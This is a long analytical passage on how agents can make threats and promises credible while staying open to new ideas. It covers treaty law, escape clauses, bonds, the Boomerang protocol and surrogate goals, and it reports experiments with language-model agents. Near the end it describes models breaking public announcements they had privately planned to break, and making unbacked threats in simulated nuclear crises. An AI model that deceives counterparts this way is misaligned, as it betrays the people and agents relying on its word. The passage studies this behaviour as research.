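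A state that has merely thought of something new would have to rely on Article 48, which lets a state withdraw its consent because of an error. The state must have wrongly assumed that some fact or situation existed when it concluded the treaty, and that assumption must have been an essential basis of its consent. It can't withdraw if it contributed to the error or had enough warning to suspect one. Realizing that an assumption *might* have been false is therefore not enough. The convention protects a counterpart more than the open-minded test does, but it also holds states to some treaties they would not have signed had they thought harder.

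The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on leaving an energy treaty, describes the rule on changed circumstances as well established in customary international law. It adds that states may invoke the rule only in exceptional cases, citing the text of the convention and its interpretation by the International Court of Justice.

Under the convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty on one of these grounds must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A state loses the right to rely on an error or a change of circumstances if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves as though it does. Its partners therefore need not fear that it will bring up an old discovery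 once the treaty becomes inconvenient. When a treaty ends, the parties keep any rights they acquired by carrying it out.

A state can't use Article 62 to withdraw from a treaty that establishes a boundary, however radical or unforeseen the change of circumstances.

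## Rules that limit which discoveries reopen a commitment

Treaty law limits when a state may go back on its commitments, and an open-minded agent could limit its own revisions in similar ways. Under any such limit, the agent will sometimes have to keep a commitment that it now thinks it should never have made. The limit builds trust only if the counterpart can check that the agent will observe it.

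### Revising except where others could exploit it

Macé and colleagues describe a variant of open-minded revision called "unexploitable open-minded updatelessness" (UE-OMU). If revising after a discovery would make an agent exploitable by some type of counterpart, the agent accepts only the policies it found acceptable before the discovery.

In Chicken, the rule leaves Alice with *ddd*, the policy of always daring, whatever her revised prior *p* on crazy drivers is, so her threat deters every normal driver. If *p* is above 1/10, she gives up insurance against crazy drivers worth 10*p* − 1 to her on average, or 4 if *p* is one half.

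Macé and colleagues reject the rule because they think it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. They add that Alice can in practice end up with a policy she no longer thinks best, since she will think of crazy drivers if she meets one. Under this rule she thinks of them only then, so she crashes whenever the rule stops her from revising.

The rule also doesn't account for how common exploiters are, since a single type is enough to make an agent exploitable. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and only a tenth of normal drivers know Alice would revise. By the earlier calculation, revising gets her −0.28 on average and always daring gets her −2. UE-OMU still requires her to dare, so she loses 1.72 to keep that tenth of drivers from exploiting her.

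The rule also does little to make promises credible. In the desert, a normal driver leaves Alice behind if he foresees that she will think of unconditional rescuers and refuse to pay. He gains nothing by making her think of them, and an unconditional rescuer who makes her think of them doesn't hurt her. By Macé and colleagues' definition, nobody is exploiting her, so the rule leaves her free to default. A counterpart who wants to rely on a promise needs some other limit.

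### Giving up revision altogether

Macé and colleagues give three reasons for an open-minded agent to fix its policy permanently. The most important for credibility is that others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate.

Suppose Alice already knows about crazy drivers and gives them a probability of 0.05, so she will dare. One normal driver in twenty can't follow her reasoning, expects her to back down, and dares too. Her average payoff is then −0.975. If she publicly fixed her policy of daring, those drivers would swerve and her average would rise to −0.5, a gain of 0.475. But she might later discover something that would raise her prior on crazy drivers to one half. Swerving would then be worth −1 and daring −5, so the fixed policy would lose her 4. She should fix her policy only if the chance of such a discovery is below about 10.6 per cent.

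She can't easily estimate that chance. Macé and colleagues leave the decision to future work because modelling it requires an account of what the agent believes about its own later beliefs. Demski discusses a related difficulty in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. An agent can show that its own beliefs are the most useful ones only by comparing them with alternatives it can write out in full. It may still expect its later beliefs to be more accurate without knowing what they will be, just as Alice may trust Bob's beliefs without knowing them because he has more information. Ideally the agent would plan for every view it might come to hold, but a later view may be at least as large as its present one and so may not fit inside it. A young agent therefore has a reason to keep its commitments open to revision, even while it is under pressure to commit before others do.

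The counterpart has to check what the fixed policy is and that nobody can still edit it, which is harder. The policy also leaves a loophole if it calls for an act that turns out to be impossible. Macé and colleagues mention being open-minded in such cases as one fallback. A counterpart who can block the prescribed act, or persuade the agent that it is impossible, could then get the agent to reconsider.

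### Announcing which kinds of discovery count

An agent could instead stay open to some kinds of discovery and closed to others. Soto has suggested agents might notice that discoveries in certain areas of thought are usually safe to learn from. He thought such patterns could conceivably let very capable AI systems coordinate without trouble, but he was unsure that they would.

If there were only three kinds of discovery, an agent could choose from eight rules, one for each set of kinds it might exclude. But it can't list every kind, so it needs a procedure for sorting ideas as they arrive. In Soto's account, the procedure could be as crude as rejecting any idea that contains the word "dare", or as elaborate as running a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each idea.

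A crude test is easy for a counterpart to check, but also easy to get round. Suppose Alice announces that she will reconsider if she discovers something about cars or roads, but not if she discovers something about drivers. Describing stubborn drivers to her will no longer make her reconsider, but telling her that steering sometimes jams will, because that is an idea about cars. Yet a driver whose steering has jammed also counts as crazy, since he dares whatever her policy is.

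Alice could sort ideas by their effect on her threats instead of by subject. She would then have to understand an idea before rejecting it, and her counterpart would have to predict how she would classify something that neither of them has thought of. She could have a copy of her reasoning do the sorting, but Soto points out that the copy could be influenced by an idea even if it never passed the idea on.

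### Escape clauses in monetary policy

Governments have long made commitments with exceptions, such as a gold standard that they may suspend in a crisis. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) models a fixed exchange rate with an exception for severe shocks. In the model, workers settle their wages before the year's shock, and the government sets the exchange rate after seeing it. An unexpected devaluation lowers real wages and raises employment. The government is always tempted to devalue, because employment tends to fall short of the level it wants.

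If the government is free to change the exchange rate, workers ask for wages that allow for devaluation, and the country gets inflation with no average gain in employment. If the government fixes the rate for good, it avoids the inflation but can't soften a bad shock. With an escape clause, it keeps the rate fixed unless the shock falls outside a stated range. The more exceptions it allows, the more shocks it can soften. But workers allow for a possible exception in their wage demands every year, so the clause affects wages even when the government doesn't use it.

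The government would still prefer to devalue whenever that suited it, so something has to keep it to the stated range. Obstfeld considers a fixed personal penalty for the policymaker, such as a loss of political capital. If society sets this penalty correctly and workers expect the policymaker to use the clause as intended, he will do so. But the same penalty may also support other expectations.

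An example with invented numbers, based on Obstfeld's equations, shows how. The *gap* is the shortfall in employment if the exchange rate stays fixed. It equals a permanent shortfall of 1, plus the devaluation workers have allowed for in their wages, plus the year's shock. The shock is 0 in eight years out of ten, 2 in one and −2 in one. Because devaluing has a personal cost for the policymaker, he does it only when the gap is above 1.5, and then by half the gap.

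| Devaluation workers expect | Ordinary year | Bad year | Average devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Gap 1.16, rate held | Gap 3.16, devalues by 1.58 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Gap 2, devalues by 1 | Gap 4, devalues by 2 | 1 |

Workers' expectations prove correct in both cases, although the policymaker's incentives are the same. He devalues one year in ten if they expect him to do it rarely, but nine years in ten if they expect him to do it often, because their wages then make holding the rate so painful. Obstfeld concludes that a clause of this kind can leave a country far worse off than an irrevocably fixed rate. Unemployment and real interest rates may even stay high for some time without a devaluation, which he thought was probably a good description of Italy at the time.

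Expectations can trap Alice in the same way. Suppose more than one driver in ten dares because he assumes she will find some reason to back down. Always daring is then worth less than −1 to her, so backing down becomes her best policy. Keeping her exceptions narrow is worthwhile only after she has convinced enough drivers that she will do so.

Obstfeld's agents know what shocks are possible. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, consider a case closer to unawareness, in which neither the right model of the economy nor the probabilities of shocks are well defined. They argue that policymakers should combine a simple, verifiable rule with some discretion if the temptation to break commitments is significant and it would be harmful to wait until they had formally learned about a rare shock before responding to it.

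### What the counterpart can inspect

Other economists have studied when it is worth checking that an exception applies. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a principal whose agent knows more about which action is best but is biased towards higher actions. The principal can pay for an audit to verify the agent's information. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes world trade rules in similar terms. A government may choose any tariff below its negotiated cap, but can exceed the cap only by showing that circumstances justify it.

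Alice could use such a clause if somebody could inspect the other driver in time. Suppose she announces that she will swerve only if an inspector confirms that he is crazy, and that each inspection costs her *f*. Normal drivers can't pass as crazy, so they swerve. She pays for an inspection only when she meets a crazy driver, so her average payoff is −*p*(1 + *f*). If *p* is 0.2, this is better than revising freely when *f* is below 4, and better than always daring when *f* is below 9. The inspector needs to find out why a car can't turn, because a normal driver might wreck his own steering to qualify.

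This clause works because it depends on a fact about the other driver, which an inspector can check more easily than what Alice has thought of. But an agent that limits its exceptions to such facts has to describe them in advance, so it can't include any that it hasn't yet conceived.

### Posting a bond

An agent can attach a large penalty to every revision instead of restricting what it may reconsider. Schelling's house buyer did this with his bet, and Obstfeld's personal cost works the same way. The following calculation extends Macé and colleagues' game of Chicken and is not part of their proposal.

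Before the game, Alice deposits a bond of *B* with a third party, who will keep it if she swerves after seeing the other driver dare. Since she has already posted the bond, no discovery lets her choose a policy under which she never did. Swerving is now worth −(1 + *B*) and always daring is still worth −10*p*, so she revises only if

10*p* > 1 + *B*.

The table shows how large the bond has to be, assuming that she keeps her threat when the two policies are tied.

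| Revised prior on crazy drivers | Smallest bond that preserves the threat | Her average with that bond | Her average if she had revised without a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 7 | −8 | −1 |
| 1 | 9 | −10 | −1 |

If Alice thinks a driver is equally likely to be normal or crazy, a bond of 4 makes her threat credible again. Normal drivers swerve and she never forfeits the bond, but she crashes into every crazy driver. The bond lowers her average payoff from −1 to −5 if she is right that half of drivers are crazy, but raises it to −0.1 if only one in a hundred is. A bond therefore helps an agent that tends to overrate new ideas and harms one that judges them well.

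She must choose the bond's size before she knows what she will discover. A bond of 9 always preserves the threat, because swerving then leaves her as badly off as crashing, but it makes her closed-minded in effect. A smaller bond works more like an escape clause. With a bond of 1, she ignores crazy drivers if her prior on them is below 0.2 and guards against them if it is higher.

The other driver needs to know that the bond exists, that Alice can't get it back, and how large it is compared with what she would lose in a crash. A discovery can change that comparison. If she learns that she would lose 100 in a crash instead of 10, she will give up a bond of 4 whenever *p* is above 0.05. Who receives the money also matters, because the other driver would have an extra reason to dare if it went to him.

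When the bond backs a promise, it can safely go to the counterpart as compensation, and it can be much smaller. Suppose that Alice, before getting lost in the desert, had posted a bond of 1 that she would forfeit if a driver rescued her and she didn't pay him. Refusing to pay would then be worth at most 99, the same as paying, however common she came to think unconditional rescuers were. So a bond equal to the payment removes the temptation to default that such rescuers create. The bond makes almost no difference if she instead thinks of drivers who rescue only people who would refuse to pay. Her threshold for defaulting then rises only from about 0.497 to 0.5, because she fears being left to die for being willing to pay.

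### Delaying the moment when a commitment binds

*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for dissolving some commitment races, limits revision by date instead of by subject. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which records when each one appeared. The protocol has three basic rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
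2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment, and submits its decision in encoded form. Others can't read the code, but when the agent reveals its decision afterwards, they can check that it is the same one.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's period ends first.

In the proposal's example, two drivers, Alice and Bob, have three minutes before they meet, and the tentative period lasts one minute. A driver gets 10 for daring when the other swerves, −20 for swerving, and −100 in a crash. After one second, Alice commits to daring. Bob doesn't notice in time and makes the same commitment a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Here, Bob has most of a minute to learn that he came second. He submits a decision to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment, and Alice decides to keep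 hers. She dares, he swerves, and he loses 20 instead of 100.

Several details of the protocol exist to keep it from starting new races. If agents could end the tentative period early, they would race to do so. If Alice could show Bob her encoded decision, she would in effect be bound before the deadline, so the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Submitting a decision immediately would also hint that the agent didn't mean to withdraw, so the system may have to impose a minimum wait. The aim is to confine the race to the moment when agents first publish.

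A further rule lets agents use ideas they have in the meantime. After 37 seconds, Bob realizes that they could both stop and he could declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. But Alice's period ends before Bob's new offer becomes binding, so she would have to give up her commitment without knowing whether he would keep his word. Under the further rule, her withdrawal can depend on his later decision if he offers this and she accepts. She may refuse in the hope of a better offer, so the protocol may need a cut-off for late offers to stop them haggling until it is too late.

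Dagon, who objected to open-minded revision, had raised a similar objection to this protocol. Dagon argued that a commitment works because the other player knows that nothing can change it, so a revocable one is only a statement of intent, and Alice would do better with an irrevocable one. A defender of *Boomerang* replied that Alice keeps her advantage because her commitment becomes final while Bob can still withdraw his. The defenders conceded that agents might find it too easy to commit outside the system. The protocol works only if the disadvantages of committing outside it outweigh the benefit of being faster, and arranging that would take a great deal of cooperation.

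Agents might also cheat within the system. An agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to encode and submit it. As long as the intermediary kept the code secret, nobody could cancel the commitment by proving what the decision was. An agent might also keep daring after coming second, to earn a reputation for ruthlessness.

The advantage of a deadline is that whether an idea counts depends only on when it arrived, so nobody has to classify it. But the agent can't use anything it thinks of too late, and its threats aren't binding until the period ends. If the drivers had been thirty seconds apart, neither could have committed in time.

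For promises, the counterpart can wait for the deadline before relying on the agent. In the 40-period example discussed earlier, the agent had a 5 per cent chance per period of making a discovery that released it from the promise, and relying on the promise from the start was worth −0.61 to the counterpart. If the promise instead becomes binding after 10 periods and the counterpart does nothing until then, waiting is worth about 1.20 to him, because the promise has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting until the deadline and he can then count on gaining 2. This assumes that the delay doesn't reduce his gain and that the system can enforce the promise.

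### When one side has thought of more

Macé and colleagues assume for simplicity that the other driver is always fully aware. Publishing a list of permitted discoveries is especially risky for Alice against such a driver, because he can search it for gaps, as with the jammed steering.

Someone who wants to rely on a promise can make it safer by first telling the promiser about ideas that might release her from it. For example, a driver in the desert can tell Alice about unconditional rescuers before he lets her into the car. If she would still pay him after hearing this, that idea can't release her on the way to the cash machine, because she has already taken it into account.

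A counterpart who is less aware than the agent can't check every possible discovery. He may suspect that the agent has thought of something he hasn't, as Halpern and Rêgo's virtual moves allow, but he can only guess what would follow. He therefore needs limits he can check without understanding the discovery, such as a deadline or a large enough bond. If he knows Alice's payoffs and sees that she has posted a bond of 9, he can predict that she will dare even if he has never heard of crazy drivers.

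He can also learn from the terms she accepts. A bond equal to her payment costs her nothing if she keeps her promise, but it removes the gain from taking his help and then refusing to pay. If she can afford the bond but refuses to post it, he has some reason to suspect that she already has an excuse in mind.

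## Surrogate goals as pledges that redirect threats

Bonds and deadlines help an agent make its own threats and promises credible. An agent that is threatened can make a pledge too. It adopts a surrogate goal, something it didn't originally care about, and pledges to respond to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against what it originally values. If a threatener then targets the surrogate goal and carries out the threat when the agent refuses a demand, he damages nothing the agent originally valued.

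According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) was the first published account and gave the idea its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea into the theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave each agent at least as well off, whichever strategies in a stated class the agents started with.

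### What the threatener gains by changing his target

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about survival, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She decides to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She now acts on *U* + *V*, where *U* is her original values and *V* is the new concern. Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, since she now dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

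This works only when Bob threatens an act because Alice wants to prevent it. If he would profit from her death anyway, making a sphere would not give him the same benefit.

Suppose Bob demands something worth 30 to each of them. Carrying out his original threat would leave Alice 100 worse off and him 10 worse off. Carrying out the surrogate threat would leave him 9 worse off and do Alice no harm by her original values. She gives in to either threat 80 per cent of the time, and he carries out the threat whenever she refuses.

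| Expected result | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss from giving in | 24 | 24 |
| Harm to Alice from executed threats | 20 | 0 |
| Bob's cost of executing threats | 2 | 1.8 |
| Alice's total, by her original values | −44 | −24 |
| Bob's total | 22 | 22.2 |

Bob gains only 0.2 by switching to the surrogate, but that is enough to make him prefer it. Alice avoids 20 of expected harm. Bob demands the same thing and gets it just as often, so neither gains at the other's expense.

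Alice could instead commit never to give in to threats. If Bob believed her, he would get nothing instead of the 22 he gets now, so he would have a reason to punish her for committing, or to commit first himself. She could also pay him in advance to leave her alone, but then she would have to estimate how often he would have threatened her and how much he would have won. A surrogate goal avoids that estimate, because she only has to copy her usual responses.

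Alice's responses to surrogate threats must closely match her responses to real ones, though. If she gives in to surrogate threats with probability *q*, a surrogate threat is worth 30*q* − 9(1 − *q*) to Bob. This exceeds the 22 he expects from the original threat only if *q* is above 0.795. So if she gives in to surrogate threats even one percentage point less often than to real ones, he goes back to threatening her life.

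### Baumann's requirements

Baumann discusses five things that a surrogate goal has to get right:

- It should not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of an exact size practically never occur, so Alice can live as she did before. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she minds spheres only when somebody makes one to carry out a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade.
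- It should draw threats away from the original goal. "Prevent murder" would be a poor choice for Alice, because Bob could attack both goals at once by killing her. Even with the sphere, he might threaten to do both in order to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests that she should mind bigger spheres more, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere.
- It should be credible. Bob chooses his threat according to what he believes Alice cares about, whether or not he is right.
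- It should be neutral towards threateners, making threats against Alice neither more nor less attractive than they were.
- It should still work when many agents have surrogate goals. If Alice's relatives also fear for her life and each picks a different surrogate, Bob may prefer a death threat, which puts pressure on the whole family at once.

Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. Better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, and Alice would then attract more threats. If other industries used up all the platinum, Bob would go back to death threats. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each set of circumstances. With many agents, he would like a shared mapping that gives similar surrogates to agents with similar goals, but he sees no obvious way for them to agree on one. Some agents might also gain by departing from it,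 for instance by choosing a rare surrogate that few people threaten.

Baumann also considers an indirect surrogate goal, under which Alice would care about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. But Bob can't threaten a goal that nobody has identified, so he might threaten her original goal instead. In a more ambitious version, Alice would pick a surrogate whose violation is *good* by her original values, so Bob would help her by carrying out his threat. Baumann thinks this version is especially fragile.

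The requirement that a surrogate goal leave the agent's ordinary conduct unchanged conflicts with the requirement that others believe the agent has it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, so Bob can tell that she wants to live. If her surrogate goal never affects her ordinary conduct, he has no such evidence that she minds platinum spheres. She could spend some money campaigning against them, but that would be a waste by her original values. Baumann would prefer that AI developers solve this by building systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

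If Bob wrongly thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, he threatens Alice's life, and she responds as she always would have. The pledge hasn't helped her, but it hasn't made things worse. This is an advantage over commitments that lead to disaster when the counterpart doesn't believe them. The advantage depends on Alice not changing how she responds to death threats. If she gave in to them less often, Bob would have a stronger reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead, but a threatener who ignored that goal, perhaps out of incompetence, would be more likely to kill her.

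### Keeping the surrogate goal

Once Alice has the new goal, she has reasons to hide it, protect it or delete it. If nobody knows that she hates platinum spheres, nobody will threaten her with one, so Baumann advises her to announce the change before she makes it. Since she now cares about spheres, she may want to adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first. She may also want to delete the goal so that nobody can use it against her. Yudkowsky argued that the idea fails because the modified agent would not want to keep its modified values.

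Baumann replies that Alice can also commit to keeping the new goal, for example by valuing it for its own sake. A commenter on his post objected that an agent with such a commitment would look for the nearest way around it, such as changing its decision theory to resist extortion or, in an extreme case, ending its own existence. The commenter preferred a surrogate that sometimes occurs naturally and is easy to prevent, so that an agent would have a reason to keep caring about it even if nobody ever made a threat. In a footnote, Baumann raises the opposite worry, that making all changes of values impossible might be a mistake if there are undiscovered good reasons to change them.

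An updateless agent doesn't need to change its values. If the best policy by its original values is to treat threats against the sphere as seriously as death threats, it will do so when Bob threatens the sphere. An open-minded agent, however, might revise that policy after a discovery.

The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this idea more precise in its 2026 research agenda, using the term concession equivalence. A surrogate threat costs the threatener something to carry out but does no harm to the target's original goal. The target's policy is concession-equivalent, with cost ratio *k*, if for any demand it is equally likely to give in to

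- a surrogate threat, and
- an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener *k* times as much to carry out.

In the example above, *k* is 10/9. A concession-equivalent Alice only has to give in 80 per cent of the time when Bob threatens to make a platinum sphere. She need not feel anything about platinum, avoid it in daily life or vote against it.

The center recommends a ratio only slightly above 1 if the policy is perfectly credible, and says a target can use a higher ratio to compensate threateners for their doubts. In the example, small doubts raise the required ratio sharply. If Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Alice is bluffing and would refuse every surrogate threat, he expects her to give in 76 per cent of the time. He therefore prefers the surrogate only if he would lose less than about 3.3 by carrying it out, which means a ratio of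 at least 3. If his doubt exceeds about 8 per cent, he prefers the original threat even if he would lose nothing by carrying out the surrogate.

Bob has good reason for doubt, because a concession-equivalent Alice is always tempted to refuse. She loses 30 by her original values if she gives in, and nothing if Bob makes a sphere. She gives in only because Bob would have threatened her life if he had expected her to refuse. If Alice really changed her values, she would no longer be tempted to refuse, but she would be tempted to change them back.

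The order of an agent's commitments matters for the same reason. Suppose Alice plans to let an AI system with a surrogate goal bargain for her next year. If she fixes its rules for refusing demands now, she will be tempted to make it very stubborn, since she expects its failures to harm nothing she cares about. If the system gets the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own rules, executed threats would harm something it cares about. The center's agenda says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

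### When the threatener knows his costs and the target doesn't

The example so far assumes Alice knows that Bob would lose 9 from the surrogate threat and 10 from the original. In reality, Bob may be the only one who knows such things as how much a killing would damage his reputation or how third parties would react to it. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) works out what a surrogate goal is worth in that case.

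His model starts with a single threat by Bob against Alice. If she gives in, she loses *R* and he gains *R*. If she refuses, Bob either does nothing, and both get 0, or carries out the threat, and she loses *T* while he gets θ. Only Bob knows θ. If everyone knew it was negative, the threat would be empty. But θ may be positive, for example if he gains a useful reputation for ruthlessness. Alice should therefore give in if *R* is less than *T* multiplied by the probability that θ is at least 0.

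Now add a perfectly credible surrogate goal. Bob gets θ_O from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S from carrying out one against the surrogate, and he threatens whichever would be better for him to carry out. If *p* is the probability that he carries out his threat, the surrogate goal saves Alice

*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O)

on average. She can raise this figure by choosing a surrogate that is cheaper for threateners to attack, but cheap threats also strengthen Bob's hand in bargaining. Baumann uses the Nash solution to find out by how much. If carrying out the threat would cost Bob *C*, and α measures how credible the threat is on a scale from 0 to 1, the two settle on a payment of

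*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2.

When *T* is 100 and α is 1, Alice pays 45 if *C* is 10 and 45.5 if *C* is 9. In general, her expected loss in bargaining is α/2 times the average of θ_S − θ_O, where negative differences count as zero.

In Baumann's example, θ_S and θ_O are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of θ_S is higher by μ. A larger μ makes the surrogate more favorable to threateners. The table applies his formulas with *p* · *T* = 4 and α = 1.

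| μ | Share of threats that Bob aims at the surrogate | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.28 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.04 | 0.60 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 92% | 3.69 | 1.03 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.93 | 1.50 | 2.43 |

A surrogate that is no easier to attack on average deflects only half of the threats. Raising μ from 2 to 3 deflects another 6 per cent, but Alice loses more in bargaining than she gains in safety. Without private information, she would need only a tiny concession to deflect every threat.

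Baumann concludes that for some parameter values a surrogate goal may not be worth adopting, however friendly or unfriendly it is. For example, if *p* · *T* were only 0.5, a surrogate with μ = −1 would deflect 24 per cent of threats for a net gain of 0.02, and no other value of μ would do noticeably better. Almost any loss from setting it up would cancel that gain. Surrogate goals look best when *T* is very large, which is also when Baumann most wants to use them.

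Alice can also weaken her position by caring too much about the surrogate. Suppose she counts the sphere as a harm of 120 and her death as a harm of 100. By the same bargaining formula, with *C* at 9 and α at 1, she pays 55.5 instead of 45. Only 0.5 of the increase comes from the surrogate being cheaper to attack, and the other 10 comes from overvaluing it. If she counted the sphere as a harm of only 80, she would offer Bob 35.5 when he threatened to create it, so he would threaten her life instead.

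### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can get a language model to respond this precisely. Their surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. A business's AI agent should be exactly as likely to give in when a rival threatens to burn $100 as when the rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business.

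They built 101 scenarios, using GPT-4 to write them and correcting most by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the money that the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore. The agent can only give in or refuse.

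The researchers compared several ways of giving a model the surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and told the model to treat both kinds of threat alike. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, in which they trained GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats with the responses that a model had given to ordinary ones. Another used ordinary program code to call the model up to three times, with no memory carried over from one call to the next:

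1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original if it found no such threat.

They also tried a version in which they fine-tuned a model for the second step.

The calls are separated so that the model doesn't refuse surrogate threats more often than ordinary ones. If the prompt identified a threat as a surrogate, the model might give in less often, because carrying out the threat would do its user no real harm. The third call contains only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, the model's response has to match its response to any ordinary threat.

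To measure the match, the researchers compared the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat with the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat, and averaged the squared difference over all the scenarios. They estimated each probability from only 20 responses, so chance alone would produce differences. Two identical models that each gave in half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025, as if they differed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the amount they expected from chance, which made some of their estimates negative.

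Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did much worse. This order held across the language models tested, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made models more inclined to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt changed responses to ordinary threats considerably, and its effect on responses to pointless threats varied by model.

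The largest side effects appeared when money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat. The researchers wrote 1,216 such scenarios, including accidental fires and artists who burn banknotes as a protest. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should act in these scenarios as it did before it had that goal.

| Method | Approximate change in decisions when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
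| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method made little or no difference to scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it does not change the model's behaviour when the first step finds no surrogate threat.

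These results show that fairly simple methods can come close to concession equivalence, but how close they need to come depends on the threatener. The researchers note that a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. In the example with Alice and Bob, if Alice gave in to surrogate threats 3 percentage points less often than to real ones, Bob would switch to the surrogate only if it cost him less than about 4.8, roughly half as much as the original threat. The experiments had no threatener who could choose between targets, so they don't show whether one would switch. The researchers suggest next measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

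The models were also old by the time the paper appeared, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better, and they may be better at working out that burned money hurts nobody. Real disputes also allow more than two responses. A business can counter hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be.

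The three-step method also helps credibility, because a threatener could inspect the code and see that the model making the decision is never told which kind of threat it faces. This might be easier than verifying what a fine-tuned model values, though the threatener would still need to know that nobody had swapped the code afterwards.

### Whether language-model agents keep their announcements

Without such an inspection, the threatener has only the agent's word that it will treat burned money as a real harm. In experiments, such announcements have not reliably predicted what language models do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a publicly announced action in one-shot games and then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. When they did, most models usually didn't mention in their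 reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make.

Models choose their own announcements in a companion study. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round an agent first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, and then acted after seeing what the others had announced. How often a model kept its word depended heavily on the game:

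| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the highest rates, the private plan had already described the deviation in more than nine cases out of ten. These agents had planned from the start to do something else, so they were not reconsidering a sincere commitment. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player must bear a cost or everyone suffers a large loss. Only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements there were in its plan, so it mostly decided to deviate after announcing. That looks more like revision, although in between it had learned only which of several known actions the others had announced and had not discovered a new possibility.

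Breaking an announcement doesn't always do harm. In a game where diners split the bill equally, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had ordered what they announced. But some developers' models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as idle talk, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds. One model might therefore take a surrogate goal seriously while another ignores it.

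Threats between models show a similar gap between words and actions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises in which models made 285 explicit conditional threats. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up, and its opponents took this into account when judging its credibility. When the crises had a deadline, though, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and defeated Claude in all three of their matches, so an opponent that had learned from its earlier conduct to ignore its threats would have been badly wrong.

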